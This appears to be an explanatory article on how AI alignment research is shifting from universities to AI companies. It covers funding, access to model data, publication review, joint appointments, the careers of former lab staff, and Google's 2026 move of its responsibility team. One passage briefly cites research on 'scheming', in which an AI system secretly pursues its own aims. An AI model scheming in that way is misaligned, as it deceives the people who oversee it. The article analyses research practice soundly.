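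Ó hÉigeartaigh has sat on funding panels, so he has seen some of these decisions being made, but he also runs a university programme that needs grants, and he gives no figures. Money is clearly still available to the field as a whole. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which gave FHI £13.3 million under its old name of Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million towards groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. The recipients include non-profits and individuals as well as universities, so the academic share could be shrinking even as the total grows.

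The $205 million in grants is not a large sum by a company's standards. Transformer estimates that the computing to train one leading model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the grants would pay for about one such model. They go much further when spent on salaries or on experiments with existing models.

Governments have begun to fund alignment research. In July 2025 the British government announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company has invested heavily in Anthropic, so the research it funds is not fully independent of the labs. But a lab has less control over any single project when it contributes to a government-run fund than when it pays a researcher directly, as Google did when it gave Shevlin $50,000 for his work on language models.

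Several university groups remain active. MIT still has the two groups led by Tegmark and Hadfield-Menell, and Berkeley has the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. David Krueger, who wrote a paper with Leike and Evans that year, is now a professor at the University of Montreal. FHI has closed, but the Oxford Martin School still has an AI governance group.

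These groups can be smaller than they appear. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that one survey of the field listed CFI as having the equivalent of 25 full-time staff, but guessed that only about a quarter of its work (the equivalent of about six staff) was relevant to governing transformative AI.

Researchers who take no company money may still depend on very few donors. Transformer describes a "tight circle" of funders connected with effective altruism who pay for much of AI safety training and research, and it discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. A researcher whose next grant depends on one foundation may hesitate to criticise the ideas that foundation favours, even though they can criticise OpenAI freely.

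### What outsiders can't inspect

A researcher who joins a lab gains access to its models, but the move doesn't reduce access for those who stay at a university. The gap in access between labs and universities would exist even if nobody had moved. Departures make it worse indirectly, because the people who know best what to look for are then bound by a company's rules on what they can share.

How much the gap matters depends on what a researcher wants to find out:

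| Material needed | Question it could help to answer | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's answers | How often does it repeat a common misconception? | Anyone |
| A model's internal numbers | How does it work out which day comes next? | Anyone, if the model is free to download; otherwise company staff |
| Versions from before release | Did a change in training make it flatter people more? | Company staff and invited testers |
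| Records of everyday use | How often does it give people harmful medical advice? | Company staff |

That is why Evans could test truthfulness from Oxford, while nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated Gurnee's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Records of everyday use are especially hard to replace with outside tests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations, and a university team tries 10,000 realistic prompts. The chance that the team sees no dangerous answers at all is:

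(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The team would probably conclude that the model was safe, while a company with records of ten million conversations would have about 100 examples to study. The figures are invented, but they show why clever test design can't fully make up for missing data.

According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies hold records of conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. They argue that this makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify a company's safety claims. They propose tiered access, in which approved academics would receive limited samples with users' privacy protected, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would receive some legal protection for sharing evidence of their own mistakes.

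An auditor under such an agreement would have better access but less freedom to publish, both of which matter to independence. The academics' samples might be too small to reveal rare failures, but even limited access would let outsiders check whether a company's published figures were roughly right.

Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. But access varies within the companies, and some employees told the publication that they had little more access than academics do.

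### Freedom to publish

A lab employee usually needs permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a result would look rather than whether it was correct, and that people avoided some projects because they expected the company to block publication.

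This is one person's account. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, had a better experience. He told Transformer that the company's commercial side had hardly affected him and that there was still room for research without an obvious commercial use. He doubted that such research would be as easy to do now.

Review can mislead readers even when every published paper is accurate. Imagine that a company's researchers finish 20 studies of its models, ten with reassuring results and ten with alarming ones. The reviewers approve nine of the reassuring studies and five of the alarming ones:

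reassuring share of published studies = 9 ÷ (9 + 5) ≈ 64 per cent

Readers would think that nearly two-thirds of the results were reassuring, when only half were. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar there was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Outside researchers could correct such a bias only if they had enough access to repeat the unpublished studies.

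Company publishing seems to have declined. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. The company may have been protecting its secrets, or its staff may have been too busy building the Gemini models to write papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* looked at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

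The same study found that industry papers have tended to be better documented than academic ones since 2018, reversing the earlier pattern. They more often give the details of data, code and methods that other researchers need to repeat the work. Companies may now publish less but prepare what they do publish more carefully. The study covers AI research in general, so this could be less true of alignment.

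Universities do not necessarily provide the checking that companies lack. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot for a planned survey of at least 30 alignment papers, looking for signs of good scientific practice. None of the pilot papers had independent verification. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that researchers rarely check one another's work even when nothing prevents them. Publishing a new paper also helps an academic's career more than carefully repeating someone else's work.

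### Conflicts of interest in joint appointments

A researcher with a joint appointment, such as Shevlin, has academic freedom at the university but works under a company's restrictions in the other job. If he writes a paper at Cambridge that criticises a DeepMind product, he risks annoying his other employer. He might also have to supervise a student who wants to study that product, or review a grant application from one of its critics. These conflicts can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because people can soften a conclusion without noticing.

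In return, the university keeps a teacher who knows how a lab works. Students may learn which problems the lab is struggling with long before anyone publishes on them. Publishing the terms of each appointment, especially who can review a paper before it appears, would help colleagues judge the risk. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with the labs usually require the company's approval before publication, but they give no figure.

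Readers of a single paper may not notice a connection to an AI company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence published by the British government, puts an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published or that has more than half its authors at one. This helps, but it misses some connections. The MIT paper on sparse autoencoders would have no asterisk, because only two of its five authors worked at DeepMind. A paper by a joint appointee and two academic colleagues wouldn't have one either.

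The paper counts can also credit academic work to a company. Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single employer, choosing first from the 11 institutions in their study. Imperial is not on that list, so they would credit a paper by Shanahan to DeepMind even if he wrote it entirely at Imperial.

### A field that grew up outside universities

The departures may matter less than they seem if much of the field was never academic. Transformer traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, roughly a decade before DeepMind existed. Most academics dismissed the subject as fringe. Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

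The researchers responded by building their own institutions. They set up training programmes, found donors who shared their concerns, and discussed results on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Many found academic publishing too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers who expect AI to match human abilities within two years have little reason to spend six months polishing a paper.

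Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. None of these reasons involves professors leaving for companies.

Transformer argues that this way of working is fast but leaves ideas with too little scrutiny. The same small group of people, many of whom are friends or live together, may fund a project, carry it out and discuss it online. The article cites a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper compares research on scheming to early attempts to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. A sceptical outsider would have been more likely to ask for a control experiment.

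The chronology supports Transformer's argument, because the habit of working outside universities is older than the labs. But the two explanations are compatible. A researcher who believes there is very little time has reason to avoid the slow routines of a university and to join a company with the newest models, so the same belief could have caused both the insularity and some of the moves.

FHI and the Cambridge centres don't fit the argument neatly, because they were inside universities from the start and FHI's researchers published at AI conferences. FHI's troubles with Oxford suggest that being based at a university was not enough to make a group part of academic life.

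Alignment has also been turning into an ordinary subject for computer scientists since then, as the growth in conference papers came mostly from researchers with no link to the older safety organisations. However, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers still form largely separate groups. The network scored 83.1 per cent on the paper's measure of homophily, the tendency to connect with similar researchers.

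### What company staff give back

Defenders of the labs can point out that people who move still contribute to academic research. Gurnee published his study of line breaks after he joined Anthropic, in enough detail for others to try the method on models they can download. DeepMind researchers wrote papers with Armstrong at FHI, with Dafoe before he joined the company, and with Tegmark's students. DeepMind also helped pay for one former FHI research scholar's doctorate.

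How common such collaboration is depends on where one looks. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) classified AI preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. In 2024 there were 15,027 papers by academics alone, 1,902 by industry authors alone and 6,412 by a mixture of the two. Leaving out the 9,720 papers whose authors' employers were unclear:

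mixed share = 6,412 ÷ (15,027 + 1,902 + 6,412) ≈ 27 per cent

Industry authors were therefore more than three times as likely to appear on a mixed paper as on an industry-only paper. Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, found "surprisingly little" joint work between the five companies and six universities they studied. The biggest labs may collaborate less than other firms, or they may work with universities that weren't in the study. Neither count is limited to alignment research.

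Collaboration can also lead academics to trust a lab too much, which a list of authors doesn't show. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* with other academics and OpenAI's policy staff in 2020. The work made him trust OpenAI more, because the people he dealt with supported independent oversight and protection for whistleblowers. He later learned that OpenAI's leaders had been putting clauses in contracts that could take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company. His co-authors hadn't known either. He now thinks that academics like him made OpenAI look more trustworthy than it was.

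That is a better argument for caution than for refusing to work with companies. The report's proposals for checking developers' claims were still useful, and several of its authors later promoted them elsewhere. But an outside researcher who works with a lab's safety team learns mainly about that team, whose members may not know what the company's leaders are doing.

### Where people go when they leave a lab

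If researchers regularly returned to universities, their time at a lab could leave academic research stronger. They would bring back knowledge that no outsider could get. The people in this field whose later careers are easiest to follow mostly went elsewhere:

| Person | Lab | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | British government |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center, then the US government |
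| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | AVERI, a non-profit |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI | Institute for Law & AI |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | METR, which he has since left |
| Toby Shevlane | DeepMind | Mantic, a start-up |

Five of the seven went to a non-profit, two have worked for a government and none took a university post as their main job. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and is now head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's counterpart to the UK institute. METR began as a project of his centre, and METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier labs.

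Seven well-known people, six of them from one company, can't show what most leavers do. Strauss and colleagues say that academics "constantly" move to company labs and back, but they give no number. In the American census data, about 70 per cent of those who left academia stayed in industry, so no more than about 30 per cent can have returned within five years. Those data count non-profits as industry, so they would not show a move from OpenAI to METR.

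Returning to a university is hard because there are few permanent posts and hiring committees look for recent publications. Researchers tend to publish less after moving to a company, and, according to the OpenAlex study, their work tends to be less novel. A non-profit or government institute can hire them for what they know about the labs, even if they have published little of it.

Outside checks on AI companies can still benefit from former lab staff. An evaluator who has worked at OpenAI knows which tests a company is likely to have run and where problems tend to go unnoticed. Governments have also given such people real authority, as Leung's career shows. But non-profits and government institutes don't usually award doctorates, so people who move there do little to replace the supervisors that universities lack. Former colleagues may also find it hard to judge one another harshly.

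Former lab staff can be among the best-informed outside critics, but only if their contracts allow them to speak. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, Daniel Kokotajlo gave up 85 per cent of his family's wealth, at least temporarily, so that he could criticise OpenAI after leaving. A researcher with a mortgage might reasonably have stayed quiet.

### Google's responsibility team

A reorganisation at Google in 2026 shows how little control safety staff have over their position inside a company. Google had moved its responsible-AI research teams into DeepMind in April 2024. Google's *Building for our AI future* said the move would bring the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled", which is also the usual argument for a safety researcher to join a lab.

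In late August 2026, news emerged that Google would move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation. The team assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), the move would bring the team closer to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

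According to iXBT, Google replied that the team would keep its access to models, computing power and staff numbers, and that the company supported outside publication. If so, the transfer might change very little day to day. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports the same worries about access and independence, but it credits the *Wall Street Journal* with breaking the story, so the coverage may rest largely on one newspaper's sources. The coverage also appeared before anyone could see how the new arrangement worked.

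The staff's concern is plausible even if Google keeps every promise. If the team found that a new model usefully helps someone trying to make a chemical weapon, the finding would be a good argument for stricter regulation, which the company's lobbyists might be trying to prevent. A manager responsible for both testing and lobbying would have a reason to present the result as mildly as possible, or to ask for another round of tests before telling anyone.

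Only people who don't work for Google can settle whether that happens, and they would need the skill to understand the tests and enough access to repeat some of them. A university researcher studying Gemini will probably have far less access than anyone on the 90-person team, but Google can't decide whom she reports to or stop her from publishing what she finds.
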